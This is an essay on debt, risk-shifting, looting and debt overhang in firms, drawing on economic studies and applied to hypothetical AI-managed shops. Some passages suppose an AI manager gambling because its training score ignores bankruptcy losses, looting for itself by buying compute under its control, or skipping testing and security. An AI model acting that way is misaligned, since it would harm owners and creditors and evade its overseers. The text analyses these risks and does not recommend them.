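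Delay alone would have increased the cost, and some of the losses dated from before the rules changed. To separate out these effects, Akerlof and Romer looked at thrifts owned by their depositors rather than by shareholders, whose managers therefore had less reason to take risks or extract money for owners. They estimated that if all thrifts had behaved like these, the cost would have been just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars, rather than about $140 billion. As a rough check, we can compare thrifts with mutual savings banks, which held similar assets but whose regulator restricted what they could do and waited for interest rates to fall. At the rate it spent on them, the whole thrift crisis would have cost about $28 billion in early-1980s dollars. Both comparisons suggest that the freedom to take on new business while insolvent greatly increased the damage, though neither is a controlled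 experiment.

### Looting

Akerlof and Romer did not think gambling explained all of this. A thrift gambling on its loans has good reason to check them, because each bad loan reduces its profit if the gamble succeeds. Yet the owners of many failed thrifts behaved as if someone else would bear future losses. Their thrifts kept poor records and did not verify what borrowers told them, and some did not even ask for a loan application.

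Akerlof and Romer called this behaviour looting. Suppose a firm is worth V to its owners if they run it well, and they can take at most M out of it before its debts fall due. They run it well if M is less than V, but if M is greater they take M and let the firm default. Once they plan to default, an extra dollar they can withdraw today is worth a dollar to them, while an extra dollar the firm earns later goes to creditors. They will therefore agree to a deal that pays them a little now and costs the firm a great deal later, so the total loss can be much larger than what they take. When withdrawing money involves fraud, the owners subtract the expected cost of lawsuits and prosecution from M.

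Their model separates looting from gambling by leaving out uncertainty, but the example can include both. At a debt of 80, the owners' best project is the gamble, worth 48 to them. They would do better to withdraw 50 in cash before the debt falls due, which carries no risk, but they would gamble if they could withdraw only 40.

The relaxed rules for thrifts made M large. A thrift could lend a property developer the price of the land and the building, a fee for the developer and enough extra to pay the interest for several years. The loan could not go into default during those years, so the thrift reported high profits, and its owners could pay themselves on the basis of those profits. Empire Savings and Loan in Texas worked with developers who traded land among themselves at rising prices, which gave a friendly appraiser evidence for an inflated valuation. It eventually paid finder's fees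 to people who brought in new "developers". Some of the buildings financed by such loans in Texas were of such poor quality that they were bulldozed.

Owners could also extract value by trading with their own thrift. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to its subsidiary, San Jacinto Savings and Loan, for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the deal. By 1990 it was clear that the companies had negative value.

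It is hard to say how much of the crisis was looting. Akerlof and Romer added up the cost of rescuing or closing the thrifts that investigators most strongly suspected of fraud and got $54 billion, which they called an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Some of that cost may have come from gambles or older losses, and other looting may have gone undetected. Their best evidence for looting is how particular thrifts made loans, which is hard to explain as gambling.

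### What each would look like in an AI manager

Suppose an AI manager runs a shop with $20,000 left. Next month $30,000 of rent and supplier bills will fall due, and ordinary trading will raise the balance to only $25,000. If the manager gambled for resurrection, it might spend all the cash on a fashionable product that will either sell out or hardly sell at all. It would still haggle over the price and chase a late delivery, because it needs the bet to succeed. If it looted the shop, it might pay the owner a large fee, or buy services at an inflated price from another business the owner controls, and then give little attention to whether the shop sold anything.

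In either case, the AI manager could act without any greed of its own, because a human owner could tell it to move the money. Developers could also accidentally train an agent to gamble. If they score it on the money left after it has paid its bills and count every bankruptcy as zero, the score has the same form as the owners' payoff, max(V − D, 0). Training the agent to raise this score could teach it to take long shots when default is near. An agent that looted for its own benefit would have to want something it could buy and keep after the firm failed, such as prepaid computing power under its control. The public accounts of Luna's shop don't describe anything like this.

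Akerlof and Romer's test for telling looting from gambling would work less well on an AI manager. They inferred looting from carelessness because experienced lenders know how to check a loan, but AI managers have already been careless with money when nobody was looting. An investigator would learn more by tracing the money. If it went to the owner or to another account the agent controls, looting is plausible. A single large purchase from an unrelated supplier shortly before a debt fell due would look more like a gamble.

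### Whom the manager serves

These arguments about gambling all assume that the manager does what is best for the owners. In Jensen and Meckling's model, the manager is the owner. Akerlof and Romer assume that managers and owners want the same thing, which they considered accurate for many of the thrifts with the worst abuses. The lecture notes explicitly assume, when discussing debt overhang, that management is completely loyal to the owner, but acknowledge that real managers may have their own goals.

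The case for using debt as discipline instead assumes a manager that values control and chooses the wasteful project unless that project would lead to default. The two kinds of manager respond differently to the same debt.

| Debt | Manager that serves the owners | Manager that values control |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Safe project | Wasteful project |
| 50 to 60 | Gamble | Wasteful project |
| 60 to 110 | Gamble | Safe project |
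| 110 to 200 | Gamble | Gamble |

A debt of 80 therefore raises the firm's value by 50 if its manager values control and lowers it by 30 if its manager serves the owners. Both kinds of manager choose the gamble only when the debt exceeds 110, because no other project can then prevent default.

The thrifts provide some evidence that this difference matters. Akerlof and Romer describe thrifts with many small shareholders, where managers who wanted to keep their jobs and reputations did not loot, although looting would have made the owners far more money. They also cite Benjamin Esty, who found that 26.8 per cent of shareholder-owned thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 per cent of depositor-owned thrifts. The two groups differed in other ways, including how fast they grew, so the gap can't be attributed to the managers' loyalty alone.

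Jensen's two remedies for waste, debt and larger shareholdings for managers, can therefore work against each other. A manager with a large shareholding has more reason to do what the owners want, and at a debt of 80 the owners want the gamble. Training or instructing an AI manager to maximise the owners' return could have the same effect. If the training succeeded, the manager would already avoid the wasteful project, so the only effect of a debt of 80 would be to make it choose the gamble over the safe project.

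## The case that leverage makes firms refuse safe investments

The safe project, the gamble and the wasteful project all use cash the firm already has, but debt overhang usually arises when an investment needs new money from the owners. Economists trace the idea to a 1977 article by Stewart Myers, who also offered the rival explanation of Jensen's share-price evidence.

### Opportunities as options

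*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976), the working paper behind that article, divides a firm's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later. An opportunity resembles a call option because the firm can pay I for an asset worth V but does not have to. A firm without debt invests whenever V is greater than I.

Now suppose the firm owns nothing except this opportunity, and must pay its creditors P at some date after the opportunity expires. If the owners put in I, they will have an asset worth V and a debt of P. They go ahead only if

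V > I + P

When V lies between I and I + P, the owners let the opportunity lapse, although it is worth more than it costs. This result requires the debt to fall due after the investment decision. If it fell due before, the owners would either repay it or lose the firm to the creditors, who could then make the investment themselves. Myers assumed perfect capital markets, costless bankruptcy and managers who act for the shareholders, so the refusal does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

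For example, suppose the opportunity costs 20 and will turn out to be worth anything between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely.

| Promised payment P | Value of the firm | What lenders pay for the promise | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 60 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The promise to repay P reduces the firm's value by P²/200, because there is a P/100 chance that the opportunity falls in the range the owners pass up, where it would have gained P/2 on average. The most the firm can raise from lenders is 16, by promising 40. If it promises 60, it raises only 12, because the larger debt makes it less likely to invest and so less likely to repay. Myers believed this was the first explanation of credit rationing that did not rely on imperfect markets.

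Lenders foresee this problem, as they do the gamble, so the owners bear the loss when they borrow. Myers therefore expected firms to borrow against assets they already have rather than against future opportunities. Sundaresan, Wang and Yang, in *Dynamic Investment, Capital Structure, and Debt Overhang*, modelled a firm that takes up a series of opportunities over its life and borrows partly to reduce its taxes. In their calculations, a firm that foresees debt overhang keeps its leverage at around one third.

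### A safe project that the owners refuse

Most firms have existing assets as well as opportunities to invest. Suppose a firm owes 80, and its assets will be worth either 100 or 20 when the debt falls due, with equal probability. The owners will receive 20 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, so their shares are worth 10.

A new project would cost the owners 10 and return 14 to the firm for certain. In the good case, the owners receive the whole 14. In the bad case, the firm has 34 instead of 20, and the creditors take all of it. The owners would pay 10 for an average return of 7, so they refuse the project even though it would make a certain profit of 4.

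A precaution, such as a backup system that limits the damage from a security breach, might cost 10 and save 28, but only in the bad case. It too is worth 14 on average. With the precaution, the firm has 48 in the bad case, which is still less than it owes, so the owners gain nothing from the precaution.

The table compares these with two other ways of spending 10. All four produce 14 on average.

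| What the 10 buys | Owners' average gain, after paying the 10 | Creditors' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 28 in the good case only | 4 | 0 |
| 14 in either case | −3 | 7 |
| A fall in the chance of the bad case from 50% to 32.5% | −6.5 | 10.5 |
| 28 in the bad case only | −10 | 14 |

The owners would accept all four investments if the firm had no debt, but with a debt of 80 they accept only the one that pays when the firm is already doing well. Myers made the general point that the more an investment reduces risk, the more of its value goes to creditors.

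The owners would accept the safe project if it returned more than 20, twice its cost. The precaution would have to save more than 80 in the bad case. The debt doesn't have to be heavy for the owners to refuse, since they turn down both the safe project and the precaution at any debt above 28, which is only 8 more than the firm's existing assets are worth in the bad case.

### Testing, security and maintenance

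Debt overhang can affect ongoing spending as well as large projects. Myers counted maintenance, advertising, research and even wages and raw materials as investments that a firm can choose not to make, because a business keeps its value only if someone keeps spending on it. Long and Malitz (1985), in *Investment Patterns and Financial Leverage*, also gave equipment maintenance as an example.

An AI-run firm has many expenses like this. It can test a new version of its AI manager before giving it access to the bank account, pay someone to look for security flaws, or keep backups of its records. Much of the benefit comes when something goes badly wrong, and in an indebted firm that is when creditors receive most of what is left. A manager that faithfully served the owners might therefore cut these expenses first. It would have somewhat more reason to prevent an accident than to limit the damage,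 since the owners keep their shares if the accident never happens. In the table, prevention costs the owners 6.5 and damage limitation costs them 10. At a debt of 40, they would pay for prevention but not damage limitation.

Creditors might require the firm to spend the money, but they would need to know what the firm was getting for it. Long and Malitz argued that loan covenants work well for plant and equipment, which outsiders can see and value, and poorly for research and other intangible investments specific to one firm. They expected firms with many such intangible investments to borrow less, and found this pattern among 545 American manufacturers. Testing an AI manager is more like research than buying a machine. A lender can check that the firm paid for a test, but may not be able to tell whether the test covered the failures most likely to ruin the business.

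Creditors could also contribute, since they gain from the investments that owners refuse. If they offer to cut the debt from 80 to 70 in return for the owners putting 10 into the safe project, both sides gain 2 on average. Myers thought such bargains possible but expensive. The creditors need their own estimate of what the project is worth, because the owners can get better terms by understating its value. Negotiating may be worth the trouble for a single large investment, but creditors seem unlikely to do it for each software update that an AI manager considers skipping.

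### When the cash is already in the firm

The owners' choice changes if the firm already has the 10 and cannot pay it out to them. If the firm keeps the cash, they will receive 30 in the good case, or 15 on average. If the firm puts it into the safe project, they will receive 34, or 17 on average, so they prefer to invest. If the firm could pay them the 10 as a dividend, they would prefer the dividend, because they would have 10 in cash and shares still worth 10.

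Myers credited this argument for restricting dividends to Jeffrey Halis, but considered the restriction only a partial solution. Owners still prefer risky investments to safe ones, so keeping the cash in the firm can replace a refusal to invest with risk-shifting. In the example, they would rather leave the 10 idle than spend it on the precaution, which would reduce the average value of their shares from 15 to 10. They would also rather put the 10 into a gamble that returned 18 in the good case and nothing in the bad one. The gamble is worth only 9 on average, less than it costs, but it would give the owners 19, compared with 17 from the safe project.

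A dividend restriction also does nothing for a firm that has no cash. After a run of losses, a firm may need new money to survive, and its owners must again decide whether to provide it. Their incentive is weaker by then, because the losses have made the debt riskier and more of any gain would go to creditors.

In an AI-run firm, these choices may be split between people and the AI manager. People decide whether to add money, at least in a shop like Andon Market, and the AI decides how to spend the money already there, so its instructions matter most for spending. As in Allen's lawsuit example, an AI told to maximise the value of the shares would take the gamble, but one told to maximise the value of the whole firm would not.

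### Empty accounts and quick projects

Debt can also block investments that the owners would like to make. Suppose a firm is certain to be worth 200 next year. It owes 80 in total and has 30 in cash, but must pay its creditors 30 this month. The debt is safe, so if the firm spent 10 on a project that returned 14, the owners would keep the whole gain. But the payment uses up its cash, and in Stulz's model outside investors do not believe a manager who says that more is needed. A later due date would solve this problem. When owners refuse to invest because creditors would take too much of the gain, a later date does not help, and the debt itself has to be smaller.

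Managers may also choose projects that bring in cash quickly over better ones that take longer. Webb (2025), in *Strategic Misreporting and Investment Distortions*, modelled an entrepreneur who reports the firm's income to a lender and can pocket part of whatever he hides. The lender limits how much it will advance until the entrepreneur has a larger stake, and so more to lose by lying. A quick project repays the lender sooner and relaxes that limit, so the entrepreneur may take it first and put off a slower project with a higher net present value. Webb notes that researchers have not studied the question systematically and proposes a way to test the prediction with data on firms' project choices.

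An AI manager with no account of its own would have little reason to hide income, but it could still come to favour quick projects if its instructions stressed never missing a payment. It might restock snacks that sell within a week and postpone a refrigerator repair that would save more money over a year. Owners might be able to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but that would not refill an account that loan payments had emptied or give the owners a reason to put more money in.

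### Why owners leave the debt in place

A firm whose debt is lowering its value could ask its shareholders for money to repay some of that debt. But Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2018), in *The Leverage Ratchet Effect*, concluded that shareholders will resist reducing debt no matter how much this would increase the firm's value.

In one of their examples, a firm owes 60, and its assets will be worth 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The owners receive 40 in the best case and nothing otherwise, so their shares are worth 10. Suppose they provide the money to buy back half the debt. The firm can then repay the remaining 30 with a probability of 75 per cent, which makes each unit of debt worth 0.75. No creditor will sell for less, so the buyback costs 22.5. The shares are now worth 27.5, but after subtracting the cost the owners have 5, half of what they started with,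 because they have lost the option to default when the assets are worth 50.

Suppose the owners can also shift risk by switching to assets that are worth 100 with probability 35 per cent and nothing otherwise. With a debt of 60, they switch because it raises the value of their shares from 10 to 14, even though it reduces the value of the firm from 50 to 35. With a debt of 30, they would keep the original assets. The buyback therefore increases the firm's value by 15, but it leaves the owners 9 worse off and the creditors 24 better off.

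The owners would gain 3 if they could buy the debt at its pre-buyback price of 0.35 per unit. But a small creditor who expects the buyback to go ahead does better to keep its debt while others sell. Admati and colleagues assume many scattered creditors, and they acknowledge that creditors who bargained as a group could share the gain with the owners. A shop that owed all its money to one bank could therefore avoid the problem more easily than a company with thousands of bondholders.

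When creditors are scattered, owners' resistance to buying back debt is harder to overcome than the refusal to invest that Myers described. In his account, owners will fund a project if its return is high enough, but owners never gain from buying back debt at the market price, however much the buyback raises the firm's value.

Owners will usually want to borrow more, even when the new debt ranks behind the old and reduces the firm's value. Admati and colleagues compare leverage to a ratchet because owners do not reduce it when falling asset values push it up, but have reason to borrow again when rising asset values bring it down. If creditors or regulators force a reduction, owners tend to prefer selling assets, even at low prices, to putting in new money.

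The ratchet is a problem for anyone who uses debt to discipline an AI manager. The owners might choose a level of debt that rules out wasteful projects without threatening good ones. If the business later shrinks, the same debt could discourage them from paying for maintenance, and they would have no incentive to reduce it. Admati and colleagues point out that a manager who stands to lose from default might want to pay down the debt even against the owners' interests.

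### When new debt leads to too much investment

Myers's result depends on who pays for the investment. In *Doubling Down on Debt*, Perla, Pflueger and Szkup (2020) let owners pay with their own money or with new debt, and found that a firm with existing debt can then invest too much.

In the paper's main model, new lenders rank equally with the old ones if the firm fails. The owners can stop paying and walk away at any time, and the more the firm owes, the sooner they do so. An early default ends the interest payments the old creditors were expecting. That income becomes part of the bankrupt firm's value, which the old creditors must share with the new lenders. The owners have in effect sold the new lenders part of the income already promised to the old creditors, and they can use the proceeds to pay for expansion.

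The firm that owes 80 can illustrate why the ranking matters. Suppose it can expand by 10 per cent, so that its assets will be worth 110 or 22 instead of 100 or 20. The expansion is worth 6 on average. The most that the owners would be willing to spend on it depends on how they pay:

| Source of the money | Most the owners would spend |
|---|---|
| Their own savings | 5.0 |
| New debt that ranks behind the old | 5.0 |
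| New debt that ranks equally with the old | 6.2 |
| New debt that ranks ahead of the old | 10.0 |

If the new lenders rank equally with the old, the owners would spend slightly more than the expansion is worth, because in the bad case the old creditors would share the 22 with the new lenders. The owners would overspend by much more if the new lenders could collect first. This differs from ordinary risk-shifting because the expansion changes both outcomes by the same percentage.

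Perla and colleagues also found that underinvestment returns if the owners can use only their own money, or if any new debt must rank behind the old debt or have no claim on the firm's assets in bankruptcy. Large bankruptcy costs can have the same effect. Repeated opportunities to invest can too, because lenders who expect the firm to borrow again charge more for the risk that later lenders will reduce their share. In the version of the model with repeated opportunities, firms with little debt and frequent opportunities tend to invest too little, while heavily indebted firms still tend to invest too much.

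An AI-run firm could therefore invest too much or too little, depending on the terms of its loans. The firm may expand when it should not if its AI manager can draw on instant credit from lenders who rank equally with the existing ones. If the existing creditors insist on ranking first, as Hart and Moore recommended to stop managers from funding bad projects, the owners may refuse to fund good ones.

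## The case that indebted managers turn cautious, and the record of human-run firms

When an indebted firm gambles and fails, its owners can lose only what they put in, but its manager may lose a job and the reputation that would help in finding another. Some economists therefore argue that debt makes managers cautious, sometimes more so than the owners would like. They agree with Jensen that managers fear default, and add that this fear also deters them from the gambles that debt makes attractive to owners.

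### A manager with shares and a job to lose

Few managers serve only the owners or care only about staying in charge. Suppose the manager of the firm with 100 in cash holds a share a of the equity and also has a control benefit, B, which it loses if the firm defaults. As long as the debt is no more than 110, the two projects are worth this much to the manager on average:

- safe project: a(110 − D) + B
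- gamble: 0.4 × [a(200 − D) + B]

The manager prefers the gamble when

80a − 0.4aD + 0.4B > 110a − aD + B

0.6aD > 30a + 0.6B

D > 50 + B/a

Without a control benefit, the manager's threshold is the same as the owners', 50. The control benefit raises the threshold because the manager has a 60 per cent chance of losing its position if it gambles. The increase is smaller if the manager holds more shares. Above a debt of 110, the manager gambles however much it values its position, because the safe project can no longer prevent default.

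Debt stops the wasteful project only if it is above 60. To prevent both waste and gambling, debt must therefore lie between 60 and 50 + B/a, which is possible only if B/a is more than 10. The table shows this range for managers who value their position at 3. These figures are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Manager's share of the equity | Manager gambles above | Debt that prevents waste and gambling | Extra benefit that would make waste tempting |
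|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 110 | 60 to 110 | more than 1 |
| 10% | 80 | 60 to 80 | more than 5 |
| 20% | 65 | 60 to 65 | more than 10 |
| 50% | 56 | none | more than 25 |

At a debt of 70, a manager with a tenth of the equity expects 7 from the safe project (4 from its shares and 3 from staying in charge) and 6.4 from the gamble. At a debt of 90 it expects 5 from the safe project and 5.6 from the gamble.

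The last column shows how much the manager must value having more to control before it would choose the wasteful project over the safe one when the debt is too small to prevent that choice. A manager with half the equity would lose 25 on its own shares by choosing the wasteful project, so its owners may have little need for debt to discipline it. The argument for debt is strongest for a hired manager with few shares. In the buyouts that Jensen admired, top managers often received 15 to 20 per cent of the equity. In this example, stakes of that size would leave a workable range only 5 to 10 wide, unless those managers valued their jobs at more than 3.

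So far the manager has cared only about average payoffs. Many people would rather have 30 for certain than a 40 per cent chance of 120, which is worth 48 on average. Suppose a manager's only wealth is its shares, and its satisfaction is proportional to the square root of their payoff, so that four times the money is only twice as good. This manager prefers the safe project at any debt up to about 93, even with no control benefit.

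Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach reached a similar result in a much richer model, which they calibrated with data from public companies. In the model, a self-interested, risk-averse manager makes the investment decisions at an indebted firm. A manager paid in equity preferred safe projects to risky ones, even though the risky ones could transfer wealth from lenders to shareholders. An important reason was that changing the firm's risk also changes its expected bankruptcy costs and the value of its future tax savings from debt.

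### Why owners might want a cautious manager

Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, showed that managers who are building a reputation favour relatively safe projects. This serves the bondholders' interests, even though the shareholders hire and fire the managers. Shareholders can still benefit, because lenders who expect caution will lend the firm more.

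Suppose the three-project firm promises to repay 75 and pays whatever it borrows to its owners. If lenders expect the manager to gamble for the owners, they lend only 30, and the owners again end up with 80 in total. If lenders know that the manager has a tenth of the equity and values its position at 3, they expect it to choose the safe project and lend the full 75. The shares are then worth 35, which brings the owners' total to 110. The owners gain 30 by hiring a manager that will choose the safe project even though they will prefer the gamble once the firm has borrowed.

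The lenders have to believe that the manager will stay cautious. If the owners doubled the manager's shareholding to 20 per cent after borrowing the money, its threshold would fall from 80 to 65 and it would gamble.

Caution can also cost the firm good investments. Suppose a fourth project returns 200 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. It is worth 140 on average, 30 more than the safe project. A manager with 1 per cent of the equity and a position worth 3 would choose it if the firm had no debt. With a debt of 75, the same manager expects 3.35 from the safe project and about 2.98 from the better one, so it chooses the safe one. The owners and the manager now disagree in the opposite direction from usual, and the debt has cost the firm 30 without any gamble or refusal by the owners.

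*Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) describes how concern for reputation can also lead managers to try to improve short-term signs of success, bring forward good news and delay bad news. It can lead them to copy what the best managers appear to do and avoid what the worst appear to do. A manager who delays bad news may look cautious to a lender until shortly before the firm defaults.

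### A credit record worth protecting

Firms have reputations too. Jensen and Meckling's basic model covers a single round of borrowing, but they recognised that an owner who expected to raise money again would have more reason to treat investors well, and wrote of the benefits of "sainthood". In *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, Diamond (1989) worked out when those benefits would be large enough to make borrowers behave this way.

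His model has three kinds of borrower. Some have only a safe project each period, some have only a risky project that is worth less than it costs, and some can choose between the two. Lenders cannot see which kind a borrower is or which project it picks. They see only whether it has ever defaulted, and they refuse to lend again to one that has. In the terms of the three-project firm, an owner-manager who can choose will gamble when

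D > 50 + V

where V is what the ability to keep borrowing is worth. This is the earlier formula for a manager who owns all the equity, with future credit in place of the control benefit.

A new borrower has little reputation to protect. Lenders cannot tell it from borrowers who gamble, so they charge everyone enough to cover the gamblers' defaults. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new borrowers always gamble, with a 40 per cent chance of success, and that the other 90 never do. Lenders who only need to break even charge 6.4 per cent in the first year. Most of the remaining gamblers default and drop out each year, so borrowers with a clean record pay 2.6 per cent in the second year and 1.1 per cent in the third. As the rate falls, the debt becomes easier to repay and a clean record becomes more valuable.

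Diamond found that a borrower that can choose between safe and risky projects may gamble while it is new, then switch to safe projects if it is lucky enough to survive. If few borrowers are habitual gamblers, interest rates start low and concern for reputation discourages gambling from the start. If too many are, lenders may refuse to lend to anyone.

The incentive fades again when the borrower has little time left. Suppose a firm has no cash of its own and borrows 100 each year. Lenders charge it no interest because nearly all the borrowers they cannot tell apart from it have only safe projects. In its last year, the firm expects 40 from the gamble and 10 from the safe project, so it gambles. With two years left, the safe project is worth 50, including the 40 expected in the last year, but the gamble is worth 56. With three years left, the safe project is worth 66 and the gamble 62.4, so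 the firm chooses the safe project until two years remain and then gambles.

American banks before the Civil War provide some evidence for the first part of this account. They issued their own paper money, which was in effect a debt the bank had to repay on demand. *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (1996) reports that the notes of new banks traded at an extra discount, which shrank for banks that survived and proved able to redeem their notes. The discount also gave holders a reason to bring a new bank's notes back for payment, which tested the bank. As the telegraph and the railways spread, information travelled faster and lenders learned more precisely which banks to trust. According to the study, this process kept banks from issuing far more notes than they could honour.

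### Firms that took less risk

It is hard to test whether debt makes real firms gamble, partly because company accounts rarely show how risky an investment is. Firms also choose how much to borrow, and a firm that plans to take few risks can safely borrow more. Heavy debt and cautious investment may therefore go together even if debt doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, studied 31 highly leveraged transactions in which the firm later struggled with its debts although its underlying business was sound. These firms had strong reasons to gamble, but Andrade and Kaplan found no evidence that they made large or unusually risky investments. The sample is small, and a firm that had gambled early and won would never have entered it. Andrade and Kaplan estimated that distress cost 10 to 20 per cent of the firm's value,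 and that the cost was negligible for firms that had not suffered an adverse economic shock. The firms' value rose slightly from before the transaction to the end of the distress, which supports Jensen's view of buyouts even where the debt proved too heavy.

Oil and gas companies allow a more direct test, because American accounting rules require them to report exploration and development spending separately. Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected these figures by hand for 184 listed companies from 1997 to 2010, a total of 1,208 yearly observations. Exploratory wells, which are drilled to find new fields or reservoirs, failed 26.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for development wells, which are drilled where companies already know there is oil or gas. In 27 per cent of the yearly observations, the reserves a company discovered were worth less than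 it had spent on exploration, but in 13 per cent they were worth ten times the spending. A well takes only a month to a few months to drill, so a large discovery could come soon enough to save a struggling company.

Indebted companies explored less, whereas they should have explored more if their managers were gambling for resurrection. On average, companies put 32 per cent of their capital spending into exploration and similar high-risk activity. A rise of one standard deviation in leverage went with an 8.5 per cent fall in that share, to about 29 per cent of spending. The share was 21.6 per cent lower among the quarter of observations with the highest leverage, and it also fell in the years before a bankruptcy.

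Gilje used the price falls of 1998 and 2008 to separate the effect of debt from companies' own plans. He compared companies that had similar leverage beforehand but owned different mixes of oil and gas, so the same fall hurt some much more than others. The estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 per cent in the group that lost most, and from 4 to 18 per cent in the comparison group. The group that lost most cut the risk of its investments relative to the comparison group.

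Gilje found that changes in the value of a company's reserves did not normally alter its mix of drilling, so lost value alone is unlikely to explain the fall in risk. The fall was also greatest among companies with bank loans, short-term debt and strict financial covenants, which is hard to explain if debt played no part. The 2016 published version reached the same conclusions.

Companies also choose between safe securities and shares when they invest their pension funds. Anantharaman and Lee (2014), in *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy*, explain that employees with a promised pension are in much the same position as creditors, because the employer owes them a fixed stream of payments and the assets it must set aside to cover them may fall short if it goes bankrupt. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that American firms with poor credit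 ratings and poorly funded plans held more government debt and cash, while strong firms with well-funded plans held more shares. This is the reverse of risk-shifting, in which a weak employer would buy shares to try to fill a gap in its fund and leave employees exposed to some of the losses. The same pattern appeared when he followed individual firms over time, so it does not merely reflect differences between cautious and bold companies.

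Other work that Gilje reviews supports the same conclusion. Gormley and Matsa (2011) found that firms whose liabilities rose for reasons outside their control responded by buying businesses in other industries, which spreads risk. In a survey by Graham and Harvey (2001), finance chiefs ranked concern about risk-shifting as the least important factor in deciding how long to borrow for. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because few respondents are likely to have been running firms in distress, where the temptation to shift risk is greatest.

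### Firms that took more

Eisdorfer (2008) found that higher volatility increased investment by distressed firms, as the theory of risk-shifting predicts. When the future becomes harder to predict, a healthy firm often has reason to wait, because it may learn something that saves it from a bad investment. Owners of a distressed firm may instead welcome the wider range of outcomes. Eisdorfer's result and Gilje's can both be right, because Eisdorfer studied when firms invest and Gilje studied what they invest in.

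*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) used hurricanes as shocks that managers could not plan, and examined which business lines American industrial companies with several lines kept after a storm. Companies in moderate distress shifted towards high-risk, low-value lines by closing low-risk, high-value ones, with value measured by average Q (the ratio of a business's market value to the cost of its assets). These companies then failed unusually often. Companies in severe distress did not make the same shift, and data on broken covenants indicated that creditors had stopped them.

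In an earlier paper, *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, the same three economists (Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee, 2012) examined whether creditors can control a firm whose trouble they have not noticed. The economists measured true distress by how soon a firm went bankrupt, and visible distress by Altman's Z-score, a widely used warning measure based on information lenders had at the time. Only firms that were heading for bankruptcy but still looked healthy shifted to riskier assets. However, bankruptcy is an imperfect measure of earlier distress, because some of these firms may have been healthy until they took a large risk and lost.

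Even the pension evidence is contested. *Risk shifting in pension investment* argues that a sponsor gains from gambling only if it is in financial distress and its plan is severely underfunded. A financially sound sponsor will have to cover any losses itself, and the sponsor of a well-funded plan has no large shortfall to leave unpaid. The study tested for the two conditions together, using data on plans' assets, changes in those assets, and terminated American plans. The results were consistent with risk-shifting. The effect was weaker in Britain, where employers with riskier plans pay more for pension insurance.

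The thrifts remain the clearest case of large-scale gambling, and Esty's comparison of their failure rates fits the idea that owners' control matters. Gilje cautions against applying evidence from banks and thrifts to industrial companies, because governments are so involved in finance.

### Investments that indebted firms gave up

Debt overhang is harder to observe than gambling, because a firm reports the wells it drilled but not the maintenance or safety work its owners declined to pay for.

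The hurricane study comes closest to showing debt overhang. Moderately distressed companies closed low-risk segments that were worth more than their assets cost, the kind of investment Myers expected indebted owners to neglect. Closing them also made the companies riskier, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from overhang and how much from risk-shifting. Some companies may also have closed a valuable segment simply because they could not pay for repairs.

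When heavily in debt, the oil companies put a smaller share of their spending into risky exploration. Managers acting purely for the owners should have cut safe development work first, because its reliable returns help to repay creditors. Some of the exploration they passed up may have been worthwhile, like the fourth project that a cautious manager refuses in the example above. Gilje's figures measure the share of spending that went to high-risk work, and a fall in that share could have raised or lowered the companies' value.

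Estimates of overall cost do not show how large the problem is. Andrade and Kaplan's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent covers the costs of financial distress in general, of which refused investments are only one. According to Gilje, Parrino and Weisbach (1999) simulated firms' decisions and concluded that risk-shifting is not a main reason for firms' choice of debt. But a firm that carefully avoids a problem will show little sign of it, and Myers expected the firms with the most to lose from overhang to borrow least.

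### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how close each firm was to default. The formula 50 + B/a implies that the same manager will be cautious with moderate debt and reckless with high debt, so a study that averages over all indebted firms mixes the two behaviors. But the formula alone predicts the worst gambling in the most distressed firms, whereas Aretz and colleagues found it in moderately distressed ones.

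Lenders' influence over indebted firms explains the difference. A firm that breaks a covenant may have to negotiate with its bank before it has missed a payment, and the bank can then insist on a say in the firm's decisions. In the example, a manager whose debt had risen above 110 would no longer be free to choose the project. None of the banks in Gilje's sample had a covenant that limited exploration, yet companies with more and stricter financial covenants reduced their risk the most. A short-term loan has a similar effect, since the manager must soon ask the lender to renew it. Diamond (1991), in *Monitoring and Reputation*, predicts that borrowers with middling credit ratings will rely most on banks that monitor them, so the firms that lenders watch are not a random sample.

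Risk-taking also depends on whether anyone who could lose money has reason to object. Lenders to an oil company had reason to, but a thrift's insured depositors and their insurer did little to restrain it. The British pension results are relevant because the insurer there charges for risk, and the gambling was weaker than in America.

The last difference is who controls the firm. Gilje's companies were listed on the stock market, and their managers had careers to protect. The worst thrifts often had an owner who also ran the business or could tell the manager what to do. Those who ran these thrifts had a large a and a small B/a in the formula. Gilje also cites a laboratory experiment by Hernandez and colleagues (2014), in which people shifted risk less when their reputation was at stake or an audience was present, which suggests that part of B is concern for what others think.

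These explanations fit the evidence, but nobody has tested them all in one setting. The studies measure risk through different kinds of decisions, involving wells, securities and business segments. Many of the most careful companies in Gilje's study had a bank monitoring them, so his result doesn't prove that managers are naturally careful.

### Which of these conditions an AI-run firm would share

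A human manager's caution comes largely from outside the firm. Lenders can rely on it because the owners cannot easily remove a manager's fear of unemployment. An AI manager's equivalent of B depends on its training and instructions. The warning to Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero may have worked like a large B, at least if the model acted on it. An instruction to maximise the value of the shares would work like a large a. If the owners can replace the warning with that instruction after borrowing, lenders have little reason to offer the cheaper credit that Hirshleifer and Thakor expected caution to bring.

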